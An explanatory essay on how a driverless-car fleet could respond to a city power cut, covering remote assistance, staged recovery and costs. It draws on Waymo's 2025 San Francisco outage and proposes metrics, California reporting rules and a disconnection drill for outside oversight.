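**In the first minute**, each car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and crosses when its turn comes. A car that can't confirm the light is out stops before the junction, or turns onto another road if it safely can, and sends a request to a remote assistant. The assistant confirms that the light is dark but leaves the car to determine when the way is clear. Meanwhile, software at the centre detects requests about dark lights from a dozen junctions at once, alerts the incident manager and stops sending more cars into the area.

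The company can share the assistant's answer with every car approaching that junction, because the answer describes the light, not the traffic. If assistants check each of the 300 junctions every half hour and each check takes 30 seconds, the work takes five people, compared with 200 if each of the 800 cars asked every two minutes. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so a car that sees a green light must be able to reject a report that the light is dark.

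**Within ten minutes**, the incident manager compares the cars' reports with the electricity company's outage map and marks the affected area for one hour. She can stop new bookings alone, but a second person must agree before the cars may cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without remote approval, because this removes a safeguard. Empty cars park outside the traffic lanes, and cars with passengers continue if their routes are still passable. Assistants now spend most of their time helping cars where police are directing traffic by hand or where cars are blocking one another. Reserve staff begin to log in.

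**Within an hour**, the centre starts bringing the parked cars back in groups, because sending all 800 together would create another traffic jam. If each depot gate can admit a car every 30 seconds, three depots need more than two hours to take them all in. Field crews go first to cars that obstruct emergency routes. The manager renews the outage area or removes streets where the power has returned. If the batteries at the mobile masts run out, cars that lose their connection follow their stored limits and park by themselves.

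Waymo already has some of these measures. It reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the San Francisco power cut, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they caused a backlog once the fleet had grown. It told its cars to pull over and then returned them to the depots in waves. But it did not suspend rides until about 55 minutes after requests surged, whereas in this design the centre stops bookings within ten minutes.

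Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly fair, since the cars handled many dark lights and the company was slow to reduce the number of cars. But the rule that made the cars wait for confirmation was part of their design, and more alert managers would still have had to deal with the effects.

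### What the design costs

Some cars will follow limits that are no longer needed. A car that misses the message that a bridge has reopened may take a twenty-minute detour, and one whose motorway permission has lapsed will use slower roads even though nothing is wrong with it.

A car that checks its remote assistants' advice will sometimes refuse correct advice. Suppose assistants give 10,000 instructions to proceed, and ten are wrong. A check that stops eight of the ten mistakes but also rejects 2% of the correct instructions would cause about 200 needless refusals, or 25 for every mistake it prevents. That is reasonable when the mistake could kill a child at a school bus, but not when the car might only brush a plastic cone. The check should therefore be stricter when a mistake could do more harm.

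The company also has to pay for spare servers, a separate fallback system and staff who are often idle. Keeping two software versions on the road means testing and supporting both. If a disconnected car drives on for ten minutes, its passenger cannot get help from the company during that time.

### How could an outsider judge a fleet?

A low rate of **requests per mile** can mean that cars rarely need human help, or that they fail to request it when they do. Companies should publish the rate alongside the share of answers that changed what the car did and the share of situations in which reviewers think the car should have requested help. They should report figures separately for motorways and city streets, because otherwise a company could improve its average by driving more motorway miles.

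**Response times** should be reported with more than an average. If 9,900 cars get an answer in five seconds and 100 wait ten minutes, the average is only 11 seconds. The share of waits over one minute and the longest wait each month would reveal the long delays. Each wait should be measured from when the car sends its request, not from when an assistant opens it.

Finding wrong answers requires an independent check. Reviewers could draw a random sample from the log and judge each answer against the recording, with extra samples for school buses, red lights and emergency scenes. If they find no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen answers, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about one in 1,000. A sample of 100 could easily contain no mistakes even if the true rate were 1%.

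California's new rules give the state some information about stops in traffic. Companies must report how long an immobilised car stood in a lane, the road's speed limit, whether the car blocked emergency crews and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. But as the California State Assembly describes the rule, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Nearly all the stops during the San Francisco power cut ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not count. The Public Utilities Commission does collect data on such stops, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports and released the power-cut figures as an exception.

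**A disconnection drill** would test companies' promises about how their cars behave when they lose their connection. After trials on a closed course, an inspector could choose 20 empty cars without warning and disconnect them for 15 minutes. The inspector would record how many stopped in a traffic lane, how long the others took to park and whether they obeyed their stored limits. Reconnecting them all at once would show whether the centre can handle the rush of requests.

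Twenty cars are too few to measure a rare fault, because even if all of them park safely, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The inspector would learn more from varied locations than from more cars on one quiet street, since cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. She should include a tunnel, a motorway, a street with roadworks and a junction where the lights are out. If the cars fail only on the motorway, the California DMV can bar them from motorways and leave the rest of the service running, because it can now limit a fleet's location, size and speed without suspending its permit.
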